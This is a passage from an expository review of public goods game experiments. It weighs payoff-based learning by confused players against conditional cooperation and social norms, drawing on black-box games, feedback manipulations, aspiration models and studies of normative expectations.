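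The reshuffled groups come closest to separating the two cues, because the screen showed what the new partners had given in their previous groups, which had not directly affected the student's earnings. The learning models fit better than the moody model in these groups, but steady habits could produce the same ranking.

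## Do players respond to what others gave or to what they earned?

After each round of a standard game, players usually see both what the others gave and what they themselves earned. Suppose a player gives 10 tokens in each of two consecutive rounds. The others give an average of 12 in the first round and 4 in the second, so the player's earnings fall from 28.4 to 18.8. If the player then gives less, the reason could be the others' lower contributions or the 9.6 tokens of lost income, and the data would look the same either way.

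Maxwell Burton-Chellew and several coauthors argue that most players react to their earnings. Their confused-learners hypothesis is that many people start out unsure or mistaken about which contribution pays best, so they give an intermediate amount. They want to earn money, and over the rounds they learn from their own payoffs that giving is costly. Conditional cooperators, by contrast, understand the payoffs from the start and give less only because the others gave less than they had hoped.

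Confusion might also explain why players follow each other. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, suggest that people mistake the game for one in which the best contribution depends on what others do, such as one where a project goes ahead only if enough people pay. In that kind of game, even a selfish player gives when the others give.

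The two accounts predict different results when an experimenter changes the game.

| Change | If players reciprocate | If confused players learn from earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Show the others' contributions but not earnings | Usual fall | Little fall |
| Add earnings to the others' contributions | No difference | Faster fall |
| Replace the other players with computers | Players give nothing | Players still give |
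| Make groups smaller or lower the return | Same speed of fall | Faster fall |
| Restart the game unexpectedly | Contributions may recover | Contributions stay low |

### Hiding the game from the players

Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, a biologist at Oxford, studied how people play when only their earnings can guide them. In their "black box" game, people decide each round how many virtual coins to put into a box and then see how many come out. The instructions describe a formula with a chance component. In fact, the box connects the players in a public goods game, and the variation that seems random comes from what the others put in. Players can't reciprocate because they don't know that other people affect the result.

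In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) report that contributions in the first of these experiments started at 40 to 50 percent of the endowment and fell to about 15 percent, much as they did in the standard game. They conclude only that the data can't rule out self-interest. Similar averages can come from individuals who behave quite differently, as the simulations of learners and language models showed.

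In *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016), 236 people played 20-round games in groups of four that changed every round. To compare how individuals played when they could see different information, the researchers had everyone play the black box and either the standard game or an "enhanced" version that showed the other members' earnings.

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, tested which rules best predicted people's choices under different information. The best predictor was a rule in which players try to increase their own income. Players who saw the others' contributions responded to them, but not when they also saw the others' earnings, which anyone who understands the game could work out from the contributions. Burton-Chellew and West therefore think that people follow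 others mainly to learn how to play, and less because they want equal outcomes. However, showing everybody's earnings might also turn the game into a contest, which would change what players want as well as what they understand.

Nax and colleagues found that, in the black box, a drop in earnings made players about 12 percent more likely to change their contribution, and made their changes larger and more varied. Players also tended to keep moving in a direction that had paid off, which is called directional learning. The same patterns appeared when players had full information, but that evidence is weaker because in a standard game earnings often drop when the others give less. Directional learning also fitted the behaviour of Horita and colleagues' students poorly.

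### How quickly can a player learn?

Earnings are hard to learn from in this game. If a player in the standard game gives 4 tokens less in a round when the others average 2 less, the player gains 2.4 tokens from giving less and loses 2.4 because the others gave less. Earnings stay the same, so the player learns nothing from them.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measure this problem with a quantity they call influence. Let N be the size of the group, R the marginal per capita return and 1 the endowment. A player's own choice can change earnings by at most 1 − R, and the others' choices can change them by at most R × (N − 1). Influence is the player's share of this range:

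i = (1 − R) / ((1 − R) + R × (N − 1))

In the standard game, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. It is lower in larger groups and in games with a higher return, so contributions should fall more slowly in those games if players learn from earnings.

The researchers first tested this question with 216 people in Oxford, who played black-box games with different group sizes and returns. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five of them mentioned anything social. The 2022 paper repeated the test with computers that contributed random amounts, and gave some players 40 rounds instead of 16. The table shows the average number of coins, out of 20, that players contributed in the last round. The correlation is between a player's contribution and earnings when the others choose at random.

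| Group size and return | Influence | Correlation | Round 16, other people | Round 16, computers | Round 40, computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 0.4 | 43% | −0.73 | 3.0 | 4.7 | – |
| 12 players, 0.4 | 12% | −0.41 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 players, 0.8 | 11% | −0.17 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 |

People learned quickly only in the small group with the low return. In the other two boxes they were still contributing about half their coins after 16 rounds, though they gave much less after 40. Burton-Chellew and West expect learning to depend on the correlation, but people learned almost the same amount in these two boxes even though the correlations differed a good deal.

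They then applied the idea to 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49 percent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in games where players had more influence, but this relation was weaker in games that showed players each other's earnings. That fits the hypothesis, since players who can see that the least generous member earned the most don't need to experiment.

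This comparison uses averages from separate experiments, so it can't show how individuals decided. Conditional cooperators might also be more patient when giving does more good. With a return of 0.4, each token contributed adds 1.2 to the total earnings of a group of three and 4.8 to those of a group of twelve. People who care about the group's total would cut back more slowly in large groups, which is the pattern Burton-Chellew and West attribute to learning. They tested four versions of this idea, along with several based on a dislike of unequal outcomes, and none fitted as well as influence did. Their tests assume that the proportions of free riders and conditional cooperators don't depend on group size or the return.

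Their best evidence of early confusion comes from ten games, with 255 participants, in which the return was above 1, so giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Participants nevertheless started by giving about 66 percent of their money on average. Kindness can't explain why they held back the rest, although spite could. Contributions moved toward the maximum faster where players had more influence.

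### Showing earnings without contributions

Neugebauer and colleagues' experiment couldn't show which part of the feedback mattered, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the parts. Their 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four. In some sessions, groups given information about contributions saw each member's contribution, and in others they saw only the average.

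| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Contributions only | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings only | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Players who saw contributions could have worked out their earnings from the formula, yet showing the earnings as well made contributions fall 1.5 points faster per round. People who understood the payoffs and cared about equality would have had no reason to react to the extra number. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) found a similar effect in a competitive game, where information about their own payoffs made players less cooperative in the long run.

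Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment can't rule out a large effect of seeing contributions. They call the effect negligible because they found no significant difference from showing nothing, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from contributions falling 2.2 points per round faster to falling about 0.5 points slower. An effect of 2.2 points would be about two thirds of the ordinary decline.

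Before the nine rounds, and again afterwards, participants also played one round with three computers that contributed random amounts. Nobody else gained from what participants gave, yet 82 percent gave something the first time, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the endowment. The second time, the average was between 27 and 35 percent, depending on the feedback participants had received. It fell most among those who had seen their earnings, which supports the learning hypothesis.

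Still, 70 percent gave something to the computers the second time. The participants then answered a question about whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others give. Only 25 percent knew that it doesn't, and 49 percent of these had just given something to the computers, which misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't easily explain. Over the nine rounds, contributions to computers fell only about half as much as contributions to people, so learning about the payoffs probably explains only part of the decline.

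When asked about their motives, 54 percent of participants said they wanted to make as much money as possible, 28 percent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, 12 percent wanted the group to earn as much as possible, and 6 percent wanted to make more than others.

### Matching a computer

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types, such as conditional cooperators and free riders, when they play with computers as they do when they play with people. People who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more.

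Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, repeated the test with 845 participants in Lausanne. Each filled in two contribution tables, one for a group with three people and one for a group with three computers that gave random amounts. With people, 76 percent were conditional cooperators, compared with 69 percent with computers, where their average contributions were 89 percent as large. Only 7 percent of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing.

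The table may encourage matching, because it asks for a separate answer to every average. When the researchers prefilled it with zeros for 64 participants, 58 percent still changed them to a conditional pattern when playing with computers. Other participants may have acted out of habit, or doubted that they were really playing with computers. The researchers reply that habits and doubts could distort games with people just as easily.

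### The replies

Several findings challenge different parts of the confused-learners hypothesis. Fischbacher and colleagues' subjects all passed ten control questions, which suggests they weren't confused, but the 2016 study found that passing such questions doesn't guarantee understanding. A person can calculate what a set of contributions pays without noticing that giving nothing always pays most.

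Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, therefore told about half of their 93 participants in Munich that giving nothing maximizes one's own income whatever the others do, and explained why. Of these informed players, 67 percent were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 percent of those who got the standard instructions. The participants then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. Informed players gave 7.5 of their 20 tokens on average and uninformed players gave 9.1, but the difference was not significant. Contributions fell by about 0.35 tokens per round, and the researchers found no sign that the explanation changed this trend after controlling for beliefs. This challenges the learning part of the hypothesis, since informed players had little left to learn about which contribution earns them the most.

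The experiment was small and could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 tokens or more. It is good evidence that confusion does not explain most giving, but it doesn't rule out that confusion explains a fifth of it. Informed players also got only 81 percent of the control questions right, so some may not have understood the explanation.

A player who responds only to their own earnings, like the best-fitting learning model from 2015, would not use beliefs about what others will give. Yet Granulo and colleagues found that players gave about 0.65 tokens more for each extra token they expected from the others. Ackermann (2019), in *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, reports that beliefs and preferences about dividing money together explain more than half of the variation in contributions, in both one-round and repeated games. These results don't contradict the experiments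 with computers, because a selfish player who thinks the best contribution depends on what others give would also act on those beliefs. Burton-Chellew and Guérin chose not to ask about beliefs because the question might prompt people to match others' contributions.

The black-box experiments and the analysis of 237 games support learning from payoffs as an explanation of the decline. But contributions recovered after Andreoni's and Chaudhuri's surprise restarts, which suggests that such learning is not the full explanation. Yet contributions also rose in Lausanne when participants moved to a one-round game with computers. Groups that saw only their earnings were down to 18 percent in the last round before that game, and average contributions in it were at least 27 percent whatever feedback participants had seen. A fresh start can apparently raise contributions without any hope that other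 people will cooperate.

Experiments similar to the black box have led other researchers to different conclusions. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, compared the standard game with one in which people knew they were playing with computers. A later paper, *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion* (2011), describes their result as attributing the whole decline in contributions to falling confusion, and treats that as an upper bound. Its own experiment withheld the information that players needed to understand the game. Learning while confused explained 41 percent of the change in contributions, which the paper treats as a lower bound. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, also limited what players knew, and concluded that simple learning can't produce the pattern of contributions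 that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct answer to the 2016 study. The researchers trained participants until everyone had answered the control questions correctly. Participants then gave significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. When told the others' total contribution, only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other got the income-maximizing contribution wrong.

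Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of the participants in the second experiment still failed the question from the 2016 study, which asks whether the best contribution depends on what the others give. They think some people wrongly believe they can influence the others within the round. They add that a sample of 72 is too small to show that this kind of confusion doesn't matter. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that no comparison group got the older, shorter training, and that trained participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than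 use it to explain cooperation.

Wang and colleagues' question seems the better test for the contribution table, because both the question and each row of the table fix what the others give. Someone who knows that zero pays best against a fixed total, but still enters higher contributions when others give more, isn't mistaken about the payoffs. This doesn't explain why participants give to computers, but Wang and colleagues suggest that they may be following social norms.

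### Models that allow both motives

Players may well respond to both contributions and earnings, so some researchers have fitted both kinds of model to the same data. In *Learning, signaling, and social preferences in public-good games*, Janssen and Ahn (2006) estimated a range of learning models and theories of social preferences. Players seemed to learn by updating their beliefs about others and to take into account that the others were learning too. But Janssen and Ahn concluded that researchers still lacked a powerful method for choosing between such models.

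Hausladen and colleagues infer what players want from their contributions instead of assuming it in advance. Their method, inverse Q-learning, estimates the rewards that would make a player's contributions sensible, given what the others gave on average. A player can switch between two hidden sets of rewards, which the researchers call cooperative and defecting intentions. Including the second intention improved predictions on data not used for fitting, but worsened the model's score on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

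One type of player identified in 10-round games starts close to full cooperation and then drops abruptly to free riding, in no particular round. These players could be punishing a group that disappointed them. They could also be learners who react strongly when their earnings fall below an aspiration level, a response that can produce the same sudden and lasting switch.

The inferred rewards can't easily separate these explanations, because earnings depend on the same two quantities as the model, the player's contribution and the others' average. In the standard game, if players cared only about money, their rewards would fall by 0.6 for each token they gave, whatever the others did. A preference for matching would make the best contribution rise with the others' average, but so would a mistaken belief that matching earns more money. The public data from Lausanne would be a better test of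 a combined model, because some groups there saw only one of the two cues.

### How much each account can claim

In the Lausanne experiment, the group's average contribution fell by 3.4 percentage points per round when players saw both contributions and earnings, and by 1.0 point when they saw neither. Roughly 30 percent of the decline can therefore be explained without reciprocity or feedback on earnings. Some participants may have given less because they had thought more about the game or reread the instructions.

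How the other 2.4 points divide between contributions and earnings depends on which is added first. Starting from no feedback, showing players others' contributions adds 0.9 points to the decline, and then showing earnings adds 1.5. If earnings are shown first, they account for all 2.4 points, and contributions add nothing. Under the usual feedback, earnings can therefore account for roughly 45 to 70 percent of the decline, and others' contributions for at most about a quarter. The 41 percent lower bound from the 2011 paper is close to the bottom of the range for earnings. When players see only contributions, the decline is slower, and reacting to them could explain about half of it. These are point estimates, and the effect of contributions is very uncertain.

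A player can match the others closely in a group whose average hardly changes, so the response to the previous average is a separate question. The contribution tables measure this response more directly. Of the 638 people in Lausanne who cooperated conditionally with people, 550 also did so with computers, and 61 gave the computers nothing. By this strict measure, concern for the other players explains the behavior of only about a tenth of conditional cooperators, though Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the share would be higher after better training. Learning from earnings can't explain the rest, because people fill in the table before they have earned anything. Most of them apply the same rule to people and computers, perhaps because they misread the payoffs or think they should give what others give.

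## In what sense is the average a norm or an aspiration?

People who think they should give what others give use the previous average as a standard for their own contributions. The simulated learners of Ezaki and colleagues instead judge their earnings against a standard, and others' contributions matter to them only through those earnings. One could call either standard an aspiration, but the two lead to opposite predictions about a player who gives little in a generous group.

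### Three possible targets

Suppose a player intends to give 6 of 20 tokens but, because of random variation, gives 4. The other three give 12 on average, so the player earns 20 − 0.6 × 4 + 1.2 × 12 = 32 tokens. The player's next contribution depends on their target.

With a fixed payoff target A, a low contributor gives less after earning more than A and more after earning less.

With a drifting payoff target, the player reacts in the same way, but the target moves toward each round's earnings, r:

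A_(t+1) = λ × A_t + (1 − λ) × r_t

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the target moves. If λ is 0.8, a player who aspires to 20 tokens and earns 32 will aspire to 22.4 in the next round. After ten rounds of earning 32, the target is within 1.3 tokens of 32.

With a contribution target, earnings play no part. The player's intended contribution c moves toward the others' average m:

c_(t+1) = c_t + h × (m_t − c_t)

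A player with h = 1 matches the previous average exactly, and one with h = 0 ignores it.

The table shows how much the player in the example intends to give next if the others gave 4 or 12 tokens on average. The payoff rows use the learning rule of Ezaki and colleagues with β = 0.4 and count 4 tokens as a low contribution. The last row uses h = 0.4.

| Player's target | Others gave 4 | Others gave 12 |
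|---|---|---|
| Payoff target fixed at 20 tokens | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Payoff target that has drifted up to 32 tokens | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Contribution target equal to the others' average | 5.2 | 8.4 |

With either payoff target, the player gives less after a generous round than after a stingy one. Drift changes how much the player gives, but not the direction of this difference, because higher earnings always make a low contribution look better. Only the contribution target makes the player give more when the others gave more.

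A fixed payoff target also has little to do with norms. The highest target that reliably worked in the simulations of Ezaki and colleagues was 1, the player's endowment, which is what everyone earns if nobody contributes. Players with this target are satisfied if the public good leaves them no worse off. The target is the same whatever the group's members have given, and it doesn't reflect what people usually give or ought to give.

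Raising an earnings target wouldn't turn it into a norm. If players aspire to 32 tokens, the amount each earns when everyone contributes fully, a free rider among three full contributors earns 44 and has no reason to change. An earnings target can't express the rule that one should give as much as others do, because a player earns more by giving less.

### Which way low contributors move

The observed changes slightly favor the contribution target. In Amsterdam, players below the others' average usually moved up, but low contributions also tend to rise by chance in both stingy and generous groups, so the useful comparison is between low contributors in the two kinds of groups.

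In Horita and colleagues' data, students who had given little gave more after the others had given more, the opposite of what they would do if they were aiming for a target payoff. But contributions fell over the 20 rounds, so both the others' past contributions and the student's next one were higher early in the game, which alone would produce a positive correlation. The low-contribution category also covered everything up to half the endowment, so it mixed students with quite different habits.

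Ashley and colleagues, however, detected no upward response among players below the average, and in Grujić and colleagues' network experiment the response of recent defectors was flat or slightly negative. A flat response fits neither kind of target, though a mixture of players with different targets could produce it.

The contribution tables are the best evidence for a contribution target, because most people's entries rise with the others' average contribution. But the tables can't show what players do when the others' generosity would raise their contributions and their own high earnings would lower them.

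### Payoff targets that follow experience

Unlike fixed targets, drifting targets can make cooperation last. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two players who repeat a game with two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player repeats the last action if it paid at least as much as the player aspired to, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow past payoffs, and occasionally a random "tremble" moves them up or down. The paper proves that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough.

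Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, uses a simple bargaining game to explain why both conditions matter. Without trembles, the players always end up earning exactly what they aspire to, and this outcome can be bad for both.

The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma of Ezaki and colleagues, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. Suppose both players defect and aspire to 1. A tremble raises one player's aspiration to 1.2, and that player, now dissatisfied, eventually tries cooperating. The cooperator earns 0 and the other player earns 5, which raises the other's aspiration above 1. When the first player goes back to defecting, both earn 1 and are dissatisfied, so they may both switch to cooperating in the same round. Each then earns 3, more than either aspires to, so they keep cooperating.

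A tremble can also upset mutual cooperation. But if aspirations adjust slowly, they are still close to 3 when the players fall back into mutual defection. Neither player is satisfied with a payoff of 1, so they keep switching until both cooperate again.

This result is about the long run for two people who always play each other. In a ten-round public goods game, aspirations have little time to drift, and when groups are reshuffled every round, the person who caused a disappointment is usually in a different group by the next one.

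The players in this model follow no norm either, since each knows only their own action and payoff. Napel calls a state in which both players' aspirations equal their payoffs a convention, a term from the philosopher David Lewis for a regularity that nobody wants to abandon as long as the others keep to it. Such conventions needn't be fair. In Napel's game, one player offers the other an equal split of 2 each or a split of 3 to 1, and the other can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. In the main simulation, the players split equally in 62 percent of rounds and 3 to 1 in 37 percent, and failed to agree in only 1.5 percent. Which split is more common depends on how aspirations randomly change.

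In Vega-Redondo and Palomino's (1999) model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma with new partners every round. Everyone has the same aspiration, which follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff. Some cooperation survives, but always among fewer than half of the players.

In the standard public goods game, players might have a similar target, their group's average earnings in the same round. A player who gives c in a group that gives C on average earns 20 − c + 1.6C, while the group's average earnings are 20 + 0.6C. The difference is C − c, so players who give less than the group's average are satisfied, by the amount they fall below it, and players who give more are disappointed. This target comes closest to the idea that the group's past works as an aspiration for earnings, and players who have it learn to give less than the others.

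### A norm of giving about 30 percent

Another model uses expectations about generosity instead of payoffs from a joint project. In *The emergence of altruism as a social norm*, Pereda, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2017) simulated the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. In each round, 1,000 players meet in random pairs and take random roles. Players start with random expectations between nothing and the whole sum.

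A player who receives more than expected expects more next time, and one who receives less expects less. The same experience also changes what the recipient will later give as a dictator:

next donation = (1 − h) × own last donation + h × donation received

This is the same contribution target, except that the player follows one previous partner instead of the average of three. Pereda and colleagues capped donations so that players keep at least as much as they expect to receive from others. In the basic version, nearly everyone ends up giving between 30 and 40 percent and expecting about the same. With large random errors, the average donation is 27 percent, within the 20 to 30 percent that people give in experiments. The result changes considerably when some players care only about themselves and never change their expectations.

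The norm emerges in this model because players copy each other and come to give similar amounts, but copying doesn't explain how much they give. When one player moves toward another's donation, the population's expected average stays the same. The average starts at 50 percent, and only the cap pushes it down. Under these rules, a population that began by giving 20 percent would not be expected to reach 30.

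The model also omits free riding, the problem that makes cooperation in public goods games hard. Dictators decide alone, so they can't be disappointed by others who share in a pool without contributing. The recipients' expectations serve as a norm, but they are expectations about what people do, and the model includes no approval or disapproval.

### Do people think they ought to match the average?

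Kölle and Quercia (2021), in *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*, tested whether the average has any such moral force by asking one set of students in Cologne to play and another to judge. The paper uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. In her account, people follow a social norm only if they have both.

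Sixty-four students played one-round games in groups of four with a marginal per capita return of 0.5. They filled in a contribution table and made a contribution without knowing what the others would give. Another 179 students, who didn't play, rated how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. They earned €10 if their rating of one randomly chosen case was the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared view rather than their own. They also guessed how the players had behaved.

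The table gives some of the average ratings, from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate.

| Contribution | Others' contributions unknown | Others gave 0 | Others gave 5 | Others gave 10 | Others gave 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.79 | 0.78 | −0.66 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| 5 | −0.35 | −0.07 | 0.86 | −0.47 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | −0.57 |
| 20 | 0.69 | −0.54 | −0.51 | −0.42 | 0.91 |

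When nobody knew what the others would give, the judges thought it best to give everything. Once they knew the others' average, they thought it best to match it, even if the average was zero. Giving more than the average lowered the rating, but giving less lowered it about twice as fast.

A low contribution can therefore be acceptable if the average is low. Giving 5 tokens is rather inappropriate if the others' contributions are unknown, but very appropriate if they also gave 5. The average determines how much players must give to follow the norm of matching, but it doesn't create that norm. Players who learn the average after every round of a repeated game may judge their next contribution against it, even if they first believed that everyone should give everything.

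Kölle and Quercia used the ratings to predict what the 64 players did. In the contribution tables, the ratings predicted choices well, and the average player valued one point of appropriateness at about 6.7 units of money. If the others give 10, matching them costs a player 5 units and raises the rating by 1.72 points, worth about 11.5 units. In the game without information, the ratings did not predict choices. The judges expected players to give 10.31 tokens on average, about half of what they considered best, and the players gave 9.59. Kölle and Quercia conclude that people comply with a norm only if they believe that enough others do.

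The method may exaggerate how exact the norm is. Judges earned money by guessing the most common answer, and if a question mentions that the others gave 10, 10 is an obvious number to agree on. When the others gave 10, a contribution of 9 was rated only 0.15, compared with 0.89 for 10, though it is hard to believe that people see the two so differently. This incentive to agree on an obvious number is less likely to explain the lower ratings for contributions much further from the average.

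These judges also considered an average from the same round, not a past one. Kölle and Quercia cite an earlier experiment by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov that asked about behavior after a previous round. There too, selfish choices became more acceptable if the others had given less.

People might follow an average without thinking that they owe anyone a contribution. *Conformity to descriptive norms* (te Velde and Louis, 2022) compares three reasons why people might contribute more when they learn that contributing is common. They may simply like to do what is common, want to do their part in return, or infer that contributing does a lot of good. To separate these reasons, the study varied what participants believed about others and how the benefit of contributing depended on how common it was. In some cases, the money went to a third party instead of the group.

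The preference for conformity mattered most. Participants followed common behavior even when its prevalence made their own contribution relatively unimportant. Te Velde and Louis reported in *How do Descriptive Norms Influence Behaviour?*, a talk about similar games, that judgments of what is right also depended more on common behavior than on actual costs and benefits. This supports the contribution target and is harder to explain as reciprocity, because wanting to repay others gives little reason to contribute when the money goes to an outsider.

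### The same average with different contributions

If players care only about the average, it shouldn't matter how the others' contributions are spread around it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tested this with 120 participants in China. Each decided how much to give in three cases where the other three members gave 10 tokens on average: 10, 10 and 10; 5, 8 and 17; and 0, 11 and 19.

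The others' average is 10 in all three cases and the marginal per capita return is 0.5, so a player who gives g tokens earns 35 − 0.5g in each. If players aim for a target payoff or try to match the average, their contributions should therefore not differ between the cases.

| Others' contributions | Average contribution, all participants | Average contribution without free riders | What participants expected others to give |
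|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 5.23 | 9.09 | 7.22 |
| 5, 8, 17 | 4.21 | 7.32 | 5.88 |
| 0, 11, 19 | 3.35 | 5.83 | 4.24 |

Participants gave less, and expected others to give less, when the contributions were more spread out. Wang and colleagues had predicted this by assuming that people look at both the average and the lowest contribution. The results fit that assumption well. Among those who were not free riders, contributions fell by about a third of a token for every token the lowest contribution fell. But the lowest contribution and the spread changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results do not fit a target equal to the median contribution, since the medians were 10, 8 and 11.

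The participants still rated 10 as the most appropriate contribution in all three cases, though the ratings were lower when the others disagreed more. So the average remained the norm, but people followed it less. Differences in what participants expected or approved of did not statistically explain the differences in what they gave.

Every participant made all their choices before stating their expectations and ratings, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choices. They also saw the three cases side by side, which probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be during play.

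When a group splits into high and low contributors, the average may be an amount that hardly anybody gives or wants to give. *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose and Polarized Norms* found that most people facing such a split preferred extreme contributions to intermediate ones. A wide spread in others' contributions also made people's own contributions more varied.

In repeated games that show players only the group's total, the average is the only norm available. When players see individual contributions, a single free rider may reduce cooperation more than the average would suggest.

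### What others do and what they expect

Players whose contributions closely follow the average may not be trying to match it. *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?* (Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni, 2025) presents two models that both lead to matching. In one, people feel bad about giving less than they believe others give, while in the other they feel guilty about giving less than they believe others expect of them.

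The two models can be compared by giving both the payoffs of the standard game, where each token given costs the giver 0.6. In the first model, someone who gives c when the others give m feels discomfort of θ × (m − c)², where θ measures the person's sensitivity. This person does best by giving 0.3/θ tokens less than the others, or nothing if that is below zero. Someone with θ = 0.1 gives 3 tokens less than the others, or nothing if they give less than 3. Someone with θ = 0.02 looks like a free rider unless the others give more than 15 tokens. In the second model, guilt rises by the same amount for each token a person gives below what others expect. A person who feels more than 0.6 units of guilt per token gives exactly what others expect, and anyone else gives nothing.

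In both models, correct expectations sustain themselves, and cooperation fails if people expect too little of one another. The models differ when people's behavior departs from what they expect of each other, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to change behavior or expectations without changing the other.

*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, a comparison of two long-term experiments, tests the effects of others' contributions and beliefs separately. Participants learned whether most members of their group contributed at least 50 points, and whether most believed one should. In the second wave, they gave 31 points on average when neither was true, 42 when most contributed that much but didn't believe one should, and 49 when most believed one should, whether or not most contributed that much.

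Both kinds of information therefore raised contributions, but information about what others approved of raised them more. This is hard to reconcile with Kölle and Quercia's view that people ignore a norm when others don't comply with it. Perhaps participants took the group's opinions as a sign of what its members would do next. The information may also have changed participants' own opinions. In the same wave, people who thought others approved of contributing did not give detectably more once the researchers controlled for people's own views on how much one should give.

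If people respond most to what others approve of, the past average matters more when it changes their beliefs about approval. The 2026 experiment *How does experienced behavior change normative expectations regarding socially beneficial actions?* measured those beliefs before and after a repeated public goods game, and again after a version in which groups could threaten to exclude a member from non-monetary activities. The threat raised contributions and kept them up. Beliefs that one ought to contribute tended to emerge after this sustained cooperation, particularly when people had at first seen the norm as loose. The average seems to shape what people think they ought to do mainly when it stays high, which is rare in an ordinary game.

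People's own contributions also affect what they see as normal. *I do, therefore i think it is normal* (2022), a reanalysis of a public goods experiment with several rounds, found that people who contributed more came to see contributing as more typical. Players' stated beliefs about what others do may therefore partly reflect their own behavior, and someone who follows such a belief could be following a habit.

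Similar questions arise about rule-following. *Why people follow rules* (2025) investigates whether people follow rules because of what they think others will do or demand, or for other reasons, such as respect for the rule or fear of sanctions. *People are conditional rule followers* (Desmet and Engel, 2021) reports that people follow an arbitrary rule more often if others do, but that learning that few others follow it doesn't make them follow it less. In public goods games, by contrast, people contribute less when others contribute little. One possible reason is that people still know what a rule requires when nobody obeys it, while players in a public goods game have only the others' contributions to go by.

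### When norms and conditional cooperation evolve together

Some theorists treat the average as determining how much pressure people feel to follow a norm, not how much the norm requires them to contribute. Tessone, Sánchez and Schweitzer (2012), in *Diversity-induced resonance in the response to social norms*, modeled a large population in which each person either contributes to a public good or doesn't. In their model, free riders feel social pressure in proportion to the share of people who contribute, so the pressure is weak when free riding is common.

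In the simulations by Tessone and colleagues, contributing costs a person 0.995, minus their own share of the benefit already taken into account. Someone whose sensitivity to pressure is 2 contributes when more than about half of the population does, while someone with a sensitivity below 0.995 never contributes. The model thus produces both free riders and conditional cooperators from one norm against free riding, because people differ in how much they care about it. Tessone and colleagues also found that a population with moderately varied sensitivities responds more strongly to changes in the norm than one where everyone is equally sensitive.

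Kölle and Quercia's ratings suggest that a low average does more than weaken the pressure to contribute. Their judges disapproved of giving all 20 tokens when the others gave 5, so they seem to have thought that the right amount had changed. If only the pressure had weakened, giving everything would not have become inappropriate.

In the models so far, people's sensitivity to the norm is fixed. Battu (2023), in *Co-evolution of conditional cooperation and social norm*, let it evolve together with conditional cooperation. Each simulated player has a threshold and tends to contribute when the number of cooperators in the previous round exceeded it. Each player also has a sensitivity to the norm, γ, between 0 and 1. Free riders bear a psychological cost equal to γ times the number of cooperators times the cost of contributing. Players with higher payoffs are more likely to spread their traits,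 and a few traits change at random.

If cooperation starts high and contributing costs little, players evolve low thresholds and a moderate sensitivity. Higher costs of contributing make players respond more strongly to the norm, but don't always increase cooperation. However, the psychological cost in this model is very large. With 50 cooperators, a γ of 0.02 is enough to cancel the cost of contributing, so even a slightly sensitive free rider would do better by cooperating. The result shows what happens to conditional cooperation when the norm strongly influences players, but doesn't explain where that influence comes from.

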